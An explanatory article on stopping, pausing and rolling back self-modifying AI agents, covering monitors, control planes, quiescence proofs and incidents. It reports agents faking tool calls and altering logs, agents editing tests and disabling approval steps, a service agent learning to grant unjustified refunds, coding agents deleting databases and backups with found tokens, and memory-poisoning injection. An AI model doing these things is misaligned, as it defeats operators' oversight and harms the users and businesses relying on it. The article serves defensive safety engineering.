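# Kill switches and rollback for deployed software that changes itself

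## How deployed software comes to change itself

A kill switch is a control, prepared in advance, that quickly stops a running system or one of its functions without anyone having to write new code. Rollback means putting an earlier version of all or part of the system back into service. Engineers built both for websites, networks and trading systems, where people write each change and the program then stays as they left it. Some newer software instead rewrites its own instructions, memory, tools or code while people are using it. A self-modifying system is deployed software that changes something that determines its later behaviour, without an operator writing the change.

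A small example is the discussion forum LessWrong, which, as a joke on 1 April 2026, let readers redesign its front page. A button opened a chat box where they could ask a language model (a program that produces text and code in answer to written requests) to change the page in any way. Readers could keep the result to themselves or publish it as a link for others to try. LessWrong promised to make the design with the most votes after 24 hours the default for everyone. Several readers made the page look like a newspaper, and one turned it into a space shooter with the forum's posts as enemies.

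One commenter spent a long conversation building a three-dimensional museum that visitors could walk through. The last request before the chat's limit on replies introduced a bug that stopped the page from loading, and the limit then prevented a repair. The commenter reported the whole design lost and asked the site for one or two more messages rather than for the previous version, which suggests that the tool offered no obvious way to restore it. In another case, a map of islands that had worked on 1 April later failed to appear, but its maker published a repaired copy under a new link.

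A model wrote a change that broke a joke front page, and the page could be repaired only through the conversation that had produced the fault. Little was at stake, but larger systems can fail in the same way.

### A customer-service agent that edits its own instructions

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can access the shop's order records, send messages and pay refunds. Two text files steer it. The prompt contains its standing instructions, such as the largest refund it may pay without asking. The memory contains notes on earlier conversations. Customers rate each conversation, and every night the agent reviews the day's ratings and edits both files.

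The operator is the team at the shop with authority to run, stop and restore the agent, and the users are the customers who chat with it. A version is one saved state of the agent or of a part of it, such as Monday evening's prompt. Deployment means putting a version into service, and in most companies a second person looks at the change at that point. A feature flag is a setting that the program reads while it runs, so the operator can turn refunds off within seconds without a new deployment. The control plane is the set of logs, permissions and commands that the operator uses to observe, change and stop the agent. A supervisor is a separate process that starts the agent, watches it and can terminate it, and that the agent cannot rewrite.

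*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment close to this shop's case. A simulated service agent kept its past conversations and their ratings in memory through 100 rounds with simulated users, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behavior held steady until it collapsed at round 60, though nobody had attacked it. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund request, and from then on it treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. The experiment used one model in one simulated setting, so the exact round means little, but the conditions that led to the collapse are all present in a real shop.

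Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, announced a more cautious system than the imaginary shop's in June 2026. It reads live conversations and proposes edits to the agent that held them. It tests each edit against the conversation that exposed the problem and a set of older cases, then shows a person the exact changes. Decagon says no edit goes live until that person approves it. The imaginary shop skips human approval, as an operator might do if the nightly queue of proposals seemed too long to read.

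### Where behaviour is stored

An operator who wants yesterday's agent back has to know which parts of it made it behave as it did yesterday. Those parts sit in layers that change at different speeds and leave different traces. Products vary, but the usual arrangements look like this:

| Layer | Who or what can change it | How fast | Usual record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Engineers; in a few systems the agent | Days for people, minutes for an agent | Full history in version control |
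| Configuration and feature flags | Operators; any agent that can write to the files | Seconds | Audit log on managed services, often nothing for local files |
| Prompts | Operators; often the agent | Seconds, with effect from the next session | History only if someone set it up |
| Memory | Mostly the agent, or a scheduled job | Continuously | Every version on some platforms, none on others |
| Tools and skills | Engineers, outside publishers, the agent | Minutes | Good for reviewed code, patchy for tools the agent makes |
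| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The model's vendor, or a training job | Hours to months | Saved copies, with no readable account of what changed |
| Generated interface | The model, at a user's request | Seconds | Sometimes only the conversation that produced it |

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that write software, orders the changes agents make to themselves by how deeply they alter the agent. Changes to tools, skills and memory alter what the agent has available. Changes to its architecture alter how it organises its work, including the order of steps and the division of labour among several agents. Changes to the weights alter how it chooses what to do. A new tool adds an operation, while a change to the architecture rearranges how all the operations are controlled, though either may be a change to code.

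Few systems can change every layer. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) compared seven systems, including their own agent of the same name, which rewrites the program it runs on. All seven can change their prompts and their tools or skills, and five can change their workflow. Only two can fully replace the core code that runs later tasks, and a third can partly replace it. The researchers' own agent is the only one credited with every capability, which is a reason for caution, but a later survey broadly agrees with their comparison. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents: From Digital Programs to Physical-World Intelligence* (2026) found that most systems keep some of the deeper parts fixed, such as permissions, the evaluator that scores results, or the weights of the underlying model.

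Operators will therefore most often encounter self-modification in prompts and memory, where records of changes vary widely. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its persona and tone are set in a text file, and OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* tells the agent that this file is "yours to evolve" and that it should inform the user of any change. That notice depends on the agent following an instruction in a file it is free to edit. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, the same folder also holds the operating instructions, the long-term memory and the agent's skills. If the version-control program Git is installed, a new folder gets a Git history. How often changes are saved to that history depends on the user's instructions and habits, so a week of edits may leave seven saved versions or none.

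The AI company Anthropic keeps a firmer record in its hosted service for agents. Every change to a memory creates a version that nobody can alter afterwards, and the operator can read and correct memories directly (Anthropic, *Using agent memory*). The agent can also write to a memory unless the developer attaches it as read-only, in which case the file system rejects the writes. At a conference in May 2026, the company added "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and reorganises the memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The operator can let the updates happen automatically or review them first (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The process writes its result into a new store and never modifies the old one, so an operator who dislikes the result can discard it (Anthropic, *Dreams*). The shop's nightly edit, which overwrites the prompt and memory in place, would be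 much easier to undo if it worked this way.

Agents can also change themselves less noticeably, by accumulating tools. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, the research group's agents install tools they need, fix bugs they encounter and document what they learn. A tool that an agent makes for one task stays available for the next, where it may not be safe. Shao and colleagues built 25 pairs of tasks around known kinds of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless and invited the agent to create a tool, and the second was riskier and let the agent reuse it. Averaged over eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. Sometimes the tool itself had the flaw, and sometimes the tool was sound but the agent applied it without the checks that the new task required. To find the cause of such a failure, an operator would have to go back to an earlier task that had appeared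 to go well.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, contrast edits to text, which an operator can reverse, with changes to weights, which they say nobody can roll back precisely. The claim holds for removing one bad lesson while keeping the good ones learned after it, but an operator who saved the whole earlier set of weights can restore it exactly.

### Differences from ordinary software

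The shop's agent differs from an ordinary program in three ways that matter for stopping and restoring it. No operator wrote its changes, those changes may alter the mechanisms used to stop or restore it, and its behaviour depends on accumulated state as well as code.

When an ordinary service starts to fail, engineers usually look first for the latest change and then for the person who made it, who knows what it was for and can often guess what it broke. The shop has a new sentence in a text file and no author to ask. Sometimes the edit is one that nobody would have wanted to stop. Hope, a long-running deployment of Ouroboros, found and fixed the cause of its sending some messages twice after people pointed out the problem. In either case, the operator has to reconstruct the reason for the edit from records. The agent may have influenced those records, so a log it cannot write to is more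 useful than one it keeps itself. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites an investigation of agents under evaluation that shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such passages, all small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries but did not confirm that any succeeded.

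*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* shows why a change can affect the controls on an agent without looking like an attack on them. The harness is the program around a model that gives it instructions, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Suppose an agent edits a test so that incomplete output passes, then gives a new tool permission to write, then disables the approval step for that tool, which was the point where a person could have said no. Someone who classes all three edits as "self-improvement" will see an agent getting its work done faster. The paper calls this pattern of changes "progressive envelope degradation".

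How exposed the controls are depends partly on the software's design. Many present systems hold permissions or evaluators fixed, so Lin and colleagues go too far when they describe a self-evolving agent as one with no fixed anchor, in which every component can change, including the logic that checks the others. Their description is still a fair warning about what an operator can safely assume. OpenClaw keeps its settings and credentials outside the folder the agent works in, but the project cautions that this folder is only the default place for the agent's tools to act. Unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines the tools, they can reach files elsewhere on the machine by using their full paths. In Ouroboros, a launcher and supervisor control starting and emergency stopping, and both are separate from the code that the agent may edit.

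Accumulated state is the least visible of the three. Shao and colleagues isolated its effect by giving seven leading models of 2025 a memory of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, including the action taken in each case and the feedback it received. In more than 60% of the test cases, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had scored well before, against the interest of the user or the business. Without the memory, none of the models did so in any case. The researchers wrote these histories by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, so the figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, not how often one will form in deployment. Telling the models to treat memories only as reference material lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

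A note in an agent's memory can act as an instruction, unlike most of what ordinary software stores in its databases, such as a customer's address. If the shop's operator restores Monday's prompt but leaves the memory alone, the note that refunds earn five stars is still there, and the next nightly edit may put the same instruction back in the prompt. Anthropic warns that attackers can also use text in a web page or a customer's message to get the agent to store malicious content, which later sessions read as trusted memory.

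### Hard cases at the border

Lin and colleagues define self-evolving systems narrowly. A system qualifies only if some signal of success guides its changes, the changes last beyond the current session, and the system makes them without a person approving each one. That rules out an agent that simply appends every conversation to its memory, because no signal of success guides what it adds. It would also rule out Decagon's product, because a person approves each edit. Both exclusions are a problem for someone who has to stop or restore a system. The appended memory still changes later answers, and the system still writes the edits that a person approves, who may approve dozens in a morning.

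Under the wider definition, a recommender that retrains every night on the day's clicks is a self-modifying system. Nobody writes the new weights, and its recommendations influence the clicks it next trains on. It is a mild case because the recommender cannot change its training schedule, so the operator can suspend training and restore the previous weights if someone saved them.

A thermostat that learns when a household gets up also changes something that determines its later behaviour, so it strictly meets the definition. But it can change only a few numbers, within limits set by the manufacturer. It cannot give itself a new function or disable its own off switch, and a factory reset clears everything it has learned. Stopping and restoring such a simple device is mostly easy.

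An app that updates itself on its vendor's schedule does not count as software that changes itself, because an engineer at the vendor wrote the change. The vendor, which is the operator here, can say what the change was for and can keep the previous version. The experience may still be much the same for a shop that depends on the app, since the app can behave differently from one day to the next and the shop may have no way to restore the old version.

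## What it means to stop such a system

Suppose the shop's agent edits its prompt overnight and by morning grants every refund customers request. To stop this, an operator could turn off refunds, end the agent's conversations, or block the next nightly edit before it makes the prompt worse. Each needs a different control, and some products sold as kill switches provide only one.

Stopping a system means ending its ability to act, including through work it has already started elsewhere. This usually requires more than ending its process, the running copy of its program. Weaker interventions leave the system able to act in some ways, and an operator with customers waiting will often prefer one of them.

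### Interventions short of a stop

Pausing suspends the agent and keeps its state, so it can resume from the same point. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controls on agents, defines a pause as lasting until a stated condition is met. The definition also allows a time limit, after which the agent resumes even if the condition hasn't been met. An operator who pauses the refund agent for an hour and returns late could find it paying refunds again.

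Throttling slows the agent down without changing how it behaves. A feature flag can switch off one function, such as refunds, while the rest of the service keeps running. Revoking the agent's credentials, the keys and tokens that identify it to the payment company, locks it out of other systems but leaves it running. It can still talk to customers and promise them money that it can no longer send.

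The remaining control prevents further changes while service continues, and only a self-modifying system needs it. Companies that run ordinary software do something similar when they announce a deployment freeze and engineers hold back their releases. An agent may ignore an announcement, so its operator has to make the prompt and memory read-only. This blocks new edits and preserves the evidence while someone investigates, but earlier edits, such as last night's instruction about refunds, remain in force.

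*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to provide graduated controls, from throttling and pausing through isolation to full termination. It also calls for a way to redirect an agent mid-task without ending the whole workflow.

Products differ in how much of this they cover. At the identity company Okta, the kill switch for AI agents is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent can then get no new tokens, but its existing ones remain valid until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. If a token lasts an hour, the shop's agent could keep paying refunds for most of an hour after it was disabled. The security company CrowdStrike introduced a switch in November 2026 that can terminate an agent, prevent it from restarting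 and cut its network access, according to The Indian Express' *Crowdstrike gives enterprises an ‘off switch’ for misbehaving AI agents*. Blocking the restart matters because many servers run a program that restarts any process that dies, so termination alone may stop an agent for only a few seconds.

### How much to stop

Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, a 2026 product from its subsidiary MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's whole account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order to halt holds "even if the agent tries to evade it".

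MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a kill switch that only blocks an agent's access to a model proxy, a gateway through which agents reach a language model. The operator has to apply the switch's policy to each proxy in advance, and it works only on gateways that the customer manages. The switch would not stop an agent that can reach a model another way, or a script that the agent had scheduled and that runs without a model.

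The right scope for a stop depends on where the fault is stored. If a customer has talked the agent into something absurd in one chat, ending that session is enough. If the agent has made itself a faulty tool, the operator needs to disable the tool, since other sessions can still use it. Last night's edit is in a prompt that every session reads, so even if the operator ended every current session, new ones would start with the same instruction. If several agents share a memory or a set of weights, the fault may have reached all of them, so the scope becomes the account or the fleet. An operator who does not yet know where the fault is can stop a large part of the service first, then restore parts as the investigation clears them.

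That assumes the controls exist at the right scopes. *Airlock* (2026) compares the controls in several frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. These controls either stop everything or act on a single call, message, task, run or handoff. None finds the other agents that have already used a bad output. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, has no command to cancel all tasks, so the operator must list them and cancel them one at a time. The framework CrewAI has no stop or cancel command, only limits on time and number of steps.

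An operator may also have to stop too much if it cannot limit the stop to its intended scope. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Global access returned on 1 July.

### Three ways of bringing a machine to rest

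Industrial machinery has long had standard terms for stopping. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which the robot maker Universal Robots and the equipment maker Schneider Electric restate for their customers. The standard does not cover software agents, so the equivalents below are analogies.

| Category | For a machine | For the shop's agent | Main risk for the agent |
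|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Remove power at once; the motion is uncontrolled until it ends | End the process and revoke its credentials immediately | Half-finished work, such as a refund paid and never recorded |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then remove power | Refuse new conversations, finish or abandon current steps, save the state, then end the process and revoke credentials | The fault continues during the orderly part |
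| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave power on | Pause the agent with its process and credentials live | The agent can act again if the pause fails or runs out |

In software, "power" corresponds to both the computing time that lets an agent run and the authority that lets it affect other systems. An operator can remove either and leave the other.

The standard requires an emergency stop to override every other function and to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment, as quoted in a manual from the motor maker JVL. Category 2 is unsuitable because it leaves the machine powered. By the same reasoning, a pause is a poor emergency stop for an agent.

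MuleSoft's switch offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which ends the agent's traffic instantly. These roughly match categories 1 and 0. The soft stop does harm if the work in progress is itself the problem, since every unjustified refund already under way would go through. MuleSoft also offers a "Restore" command that returns the agent to its exact state just before the stop. This is ideal after a false alarm, but it doesn't roll the agent back to an earlier version, so after a bad overnight edit the agent would resume running with the bad prompt.

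A category 0 stop removes power immediately, which makes a walking humanoid robot fall over. The robot in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore comes to a standing halt and keeps the power it needs to balance. *ARC-2* (2026), a framework for governing AI systems in service, distinguishes withdrawing a system's authority from stopping it physically. Its sequence allows time for a handover, moves to a controlled stop of category 1 or 2 if the handover takes too long, and removes power immediately only if a hard safety limit is breached.

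### When the stopped system is in the way

A safe stopped state is one in which a system can remain without causing harm. Waymo's driverless taxis showed how much this depends on a system's surroundings when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco in December 2025.

The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes requests a confirmation check before driving on. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports a spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Some answers came late, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. When city officials urged residents to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

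A single car at a dark junction can sensibly stop and wait for an answer. Waymo introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they worked in smaller outages. They depended on quick answers, but the blackout sent so many cars to dark junctions at once that the answers slowed down. The kerb is a better place to stop, but a car has to keep driving for a while to reach it, so a category 0 stop would have left the whole fleet standing in the road.

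Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of dead traffic lights, and doesn't give figures for how many of its cars waited or for how long. Its account is good evidence that the halted cars made the gridlock worse, but doesn't show by how much. Waymo's remedy was to send the cars information about regional outages so that they would cross junctions with dead lights more decisively.

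This incident did not depend on software changing itself, but stopping a system that does change itself would raise the same problem. If the shop's operator ends the agent in the middle of 300 conversations, some customers will have posted their goods back and heard nothing about their refunds. It would be better to tell each customer that a person will reply, pass the conversation to the staff and only then end the process. Even so, 300 conversations reaching a staff of four in the same minute would create a backlog much like Waymo's.

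### Work that outlives the process

The opposite failure is a system that looks stopped and is still acting. Perez contrasts an escalator, which one button halts completely, with AI agents, whose activity may continue elsewhere after a stop at one point. The shop's agent could leave work behind in several places:

- **A queue.** The mail service has accepted 200 messages from the agent and will send them whether or not the agent still exists.
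- **A schedule.** The agent arranged for a reminder to go out every morning, and a separate scheduler runs that job.
- **A webhook.** This is an address that another company's system calls when something happens. When a courier reports a returned parcel, the call may start a fresh copy of the agent.
- **A subtask.** The agent passed a batch of complaints to a second agent, which another company runs.
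- **A delegated credential.** The second agent received its own token, which may keep working after the operator revokes the first.

In ordinary software, an engineer set up most of the schedules and tools and could list them. A self-modifying agent may have recently created a schedule or tool itself, so the operator has to find it before stopping it.

Even commands meant to stop an agent's work may fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks with small programs that involved no language model, and recorded when each action happened relative to a pause, cancellation or timeout. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In the five that use Python, this happened when the tool ran on a worker thread, a separate line of execution inside the same program. Three of those five cancelled cleanly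 when the same tool ran in another mode, so whether a cancel command works can depend on a programming detail that the operator never sees.

Pausing for approval left a different gap, because other actions in the same step could still run. Khan found this in all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action. For example, an agent might ask permission to pay a refund and, in the same step, message the customer that the money is on its way. If the operator then rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect it. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one framework, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

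Khan did not measure production systems, so it is less certain how often this would happen in them. When Khan connected live models to the unmodified frameworks, an action got through the gap in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a benchmark with more natural tasks, the gap never opened because the models made their changes one at a time.

### Proving that nothing can still act

Quiescence means that nothing started under the system's authority is still running or able to act. This is stricter than requiring the process to have exited, and harder to check. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent shows every ordinary sign of having stopped, but work it started continues. The agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and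 sees its process exit. A remote worker then picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase.

Terminating the remote worker as well may be wrong, because it could also be working for someone else. Zhu and Wang therefore ask a narrower question than whether everything is idle. They start from a root, the original grant of authority from which the agent's permissions descend, and ask whether that root can still cause anything new. They call the answer they want root-scoped quiescence, and their protocol reaches it in four stages:

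1. **Cut.** A permanent record retires the current version of the grant. From then on the issuer refuses to create, delegate or enlarge any permission under it. Work that already has permission can still proceed.
2. **Fence.** Each sink, a place where an action becomes final, such as the payment company, installs a barrier. It rejects every later attempt that relies on the retired grant.
3. **Account.** Each provider lists the tasks, tokens, timers and messages that depended on the grant, and shows how each one ended. A message that passed between two providers must have exactly one recorded sending and one recorded end, so that it cannot vanish between two empty queues.
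4. **Combine.** A verifier checks the providers' signed statements together and returns one of three verdicts: quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

A worker that also has permission from another root may continue, but only after the system has switched the worker's remaining work to that permission and recorded the switch.

The certificate that follows a "quiescent" verdict is a claim that three conditions hold at every listed sink, where *c* is the cut and *b* is the fence at that sink. First, *b* comes after *c*. Second, every action that the sink accepted under the old grant, and that was still open at *c* or arrived later, comes before *b* and has a receipt. Third, the sink accepts nothing under that grant after *b*. A sink may therefore accept an action between the cut and the fence, provided the action has a receipt. The certificate does not cover whether the agent's processes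 have ended, whether the task is complete or whether anyone has reversed earlier actions.

The claim rests on nine assumptions, and two more guarantee that the procedure eventually finishes. The assumptions include that nobody can forge a statement, that a crash cannot undo a cut or a fence, that every new permission passes through the issuer, and that every piece of work carries a record of the grant it depends on. The most demanding are that each sink can install a fence and list what it accepted before the fence, and that the manifest lists every provider, sink and channel the agent's work could reach.

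The manifest is hardest to keep complete when an agent modifies itself. If the agent sets a new timer on a scheduler listed in the manifest, the scheduler will report the timer. But if it writes a tool that calls an unregistered service, the verifier could issue a certificate while the tool is still running. Zhu and Wang exclude such unlisted paths from their proof and rely on audits of the manifest to find them. They also prove that if the agent can reach a provider that offers neither a complete list nor an enforceable fence, no observer can always tell whether the system is quiescent. The correct verdict is then "indeterminate", and waiting longer cannot change it to "quiescent".

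In their experiment, the sink rejected a late action only when a fence was in place. A separate process scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then presented the action anyway. The sink accepted it in both trials with cancellation alone, and again with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the sink rejected the action in both trials, as well as after a restart and when a second process was working from outdated information. All 17 test cases came out as expected. They ran on one local system with inert records standing in for payments, so they support the logic of the protocol but do not establish that any real payment or mail company could meet its assumptions.

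### Adding up the exposure

Most operators will have no such certificate during an incident, but they can estimate how much harm will occur before the stop takes effect. Suppose the shop's agent sends 40 wrong messages a minute. The operator needs 10 minutes to detect the fault, 5 to decide on a stop and 1 to reach the switch. At that point another 200 messages sit in a queue that still drains. The exposure, the number of wrong messages that customers eventually receive, is

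40 × (10 + 5 + 1) + 200 = 840.

If reaching the switch takes 30 minutes, perhaps because the person with the password is on a train, the exposure is

40 × (10 + 5 + 30) + 200 = 2,000.

Each remedy reduces one term. The table applies them one at a time to both cases.

| Remedy | Term it reduces | Total, switch 1 minute away | Total, switch 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 840 | 2,000 |
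| Better monitoring | Detection, from 10 minutes to 5 | 640 | 1,800 |
| Clear authority to stop | Decision, from 5 minutes to 1 | 680 | 1,840 |
| Quick access to the switch | Reaching it, from 30 minutes to 1 | 840 (already quick) | 840 |
| A fence on the queue | Queued messages, from 200 to none | 640 | 1,800 |
| A sending limit | Rate, from 40 a minute to 20 | 520 | 1,100 |

Each minute saved, at any stage, prevents 40 messages, so it makes sense to start with the minutes that are easiest to save. In the first case, the queue does as much harm as five minutes of delay, and a soft stop that lets it drain does not prevent that harm. Unlike the other measures, the sending limit reduces the number of messages sent during every minute of delay, including delays that nobody foresaw. It would also hold back legitimate messages on a busy day, so a shop whose normal peak was 35 messages a minute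 could not set it at 20.

Some organisations limit how long responders can take to decide. Axios reports that when an automated monitor alerts responders at OpenAI to an agent that appears to be doing something dangerous, they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. At the shop's rate, 30 minutes of deciding would allow another 1,200 messages. The delay can also be long when the switch is within reach. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator at a station near Boston and died ten days later. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

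The sum treats all messages as equally harmful and the rate as constant. Some messages will do more harm than others, and compensation can later offset some of them, for example an apology with a voucher. If the system modifies itself, its fault may develop over several edits, in which case the 10 minutes of detection have no clear starting point. The system may also store customers' replies to the faulty messages in its memory, so the harm can continue after the stop.

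### When the switch causes the outage

The exposure sum holds only if the switch works. On 5 December 2025, using a kill switch caused an outage at Cloudflare, which relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites. The company's own account (Cloudflare, 2025) describes the failure step by step.

Cloudflare engineers wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used web technology. They began raising the amount of each web request that the company's firewall could inspect from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, releasing the change gradually. During the release, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch built for disabling faulty rules.

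The switch had worked in earlier incidents, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs a second set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the second set, but later code tried to read that set's results and failed because there were none. Websites that used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and a common set of its firewall rules began to return errors for almost every request. The affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves. The bug had been in the code for years. It was not in the company's newer software, which is written in a language that prevents this kind of error.

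Cloudflare's timeline illustrates the terms of an exposure sum. The change went out at 08:47 and reached the whole network within a minute. Cloudflare declared an incident at 08:50 after automated alerts. Engineers reverted the change at 09:11, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. Detection took 3 of the 25 minutes, so faster alerts could have saved at most 3 minutes. Spreading the repair took 1 minute. The other 21 minutes passed between the alert and the revert, and Cloudflare's account does not divide them into diagnosis, decision and access.

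The switch relied on a configuration system that sends a change to every server within seconds, without first trying it on a small share of them. An emergency stop needs that speed, but here it spread the fault everywhere before anyone could see it. The testing tool was harming no one, so the engineers could have turned it off gradually. An operator could reasonably keep the instant route for emergencies and send routine shutdowns through a gradual one.

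People wrote all the code involved, so the outage is direct evidence only about ordinary software. But it shows that a switch with a good record can fail on a new kind of target, and a self-modifying system can produce new kinds of target overnight. A test of the shop's refund switch in May covers only the tools the agent had then. By June the agent may have built a tool that combines refunds with stock records, and turning off refunds could leave that tool waiting for a result that never arrives. The agent might also hand out vouchers instead, if its memory still links generosity with five-star ratings. The operator can check for both problems by trying the switch on a copy of the current version and watching the copy for a while after refunds stop.

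## Keeping the switch out of the system's reach

Testing a switch on a copy of the agent helps only if the switch still works on the day the operator needs it. A self-modifying system may by then have rewritten a file that the switch depends on, or deleted the saved version that the operator meant to restore. The argument for keeping the controls separate from the system has three steps:

1. A system can change anything it can write to.
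2. If it can write to a stop control or a recovery copy, it can disable or destroy it, by mistake as easily as on purpose.
3. Both must therefore lie outside its write access.

The first step is nearly true by definition, but operators often misjudge what a system can write to. The second step needs evidence that such mistakes happen. An incident in April 2026 is relevant to both steps.

### A deleted database and its backups

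PocketOS makes software that rental companies use for reservations and customer records. One of its coding agents, running a Claude model inside the code editor Cursor, was working in staging, a separate environment for trying out changes. It ran into a problem with credentials and tried to solve it alone. It found a token for the company's hosting service, Railway, on the user's machine and used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the token was intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions.

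This agent was nominally working away from the live data, but it gained write access by reading a file that contained a token. The first step of the argument still holds, but "can write to" has to include everything the system could reach with any credential it can find, as well as whatever outsiders can get the system to do. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* describes a reported flaw in a connection between Cursor and the database service Supabase, where text supplied by users could take effect with the agent's own authority.

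The second step also holds up. Nobody attacked PocketOS, and the agent was not trying to get rid of its backups. According to Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent took deletion for a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the developer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, recounts a similar accident two months earlier, when a coding agent wiped the infrastructure of a course platform, including two and a half years of students' work and all the automated snapshots. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the database in about 24 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent had advised him against putting two websites on the same infrastructure, but he thought separate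 setups weren't worth the trouble.

Two incidents are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent can destroy a recovery copy without any motive if it has permission. Neither agent was modifying itself, but the evidence applies directly to systems that do, because the damage depended on what each agent could access. A self-modifying system may also gain more access after the operator has checked what it can reach.

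### What has to be out of reach

PocketOS founder Jer Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A single command to Railway could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation. PocketOS's latest surviving restore point was months old, so the company began rebuilding what it could by hand.

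Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it, apparently in full. Railway keeps disaster copies at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't identify which copy the restored data came from, but explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. A recovery copy therefore has to be kept away from the agent, but it also has to be recent, and the operator has to be able to find it.

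In another respect, the third step is stricter than necessary. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but deletions through its API took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to both. An agent with the right token can still order a deletion, but people now have 48 hours to undo it. That may not be long enough, since a deletion ordered at six on a Friday evening would become final at six on Sunday, perhaps before anyone was back at work.

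A delay is much more acceptable for stored data than for a stop control. If an agent disables the switch and the operator can undo that only after searching for an hour, the operator can't use the switch during the hour it is needed. The strict version of the argument therefore holds for the stop control.

Some operators will want the strict version for their data too. Snowflake's *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day* (2026) describes write-once backups that no user, role or agent can alter or delete, not even the account administrator. Snowflake sells the product, but its reasoning is sound. Ordinary backups often sit in the same account as the data, under the same permissions, so an agent with enough authority to do its work may also be able to destroy the backups. But the operator can't delete a write-once copy either, even one that contains a customer's message full of hostile instructions.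 The shop could get most of the benefit by copying the agent's prompt and memory every evening to a second account, whose password is never stored or entered on the machine the agent runs on.

### Listing what the agent may change

An operator who lets an agent change some settings has to specify which others are off limits. A denylist names the forbidden settings and permits all others, while an allowlist names the permitted settings and refuses all others. The two lists can describe the same boundary at first, but they treat settings added later differently. Under a denylist, the agent can change a new setting until someone remembers to forbid it, whereas an allowlist blocks the change until someone decides to permit it.

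OpenClaw gives agents a tool that can edit the configuration of its gateway. Until spring 2026, its developers maintained by hand a denylist of settings the tool could not change. The GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reports that the list fell behind as the software gained new settings. The unlisted settings affected things such as how the software ran commands, where it forwarded credentials and which policies the operator had imposed. A model acting on hostile instructions could have changed them, and the changes could have survived a restart. OpenClaw replaced the denylist with an allowlist that covers only a few settings for prompts, the choice of model and how the agent responds to mentions. The tool now rejects every other edit before it reaches the gateway.

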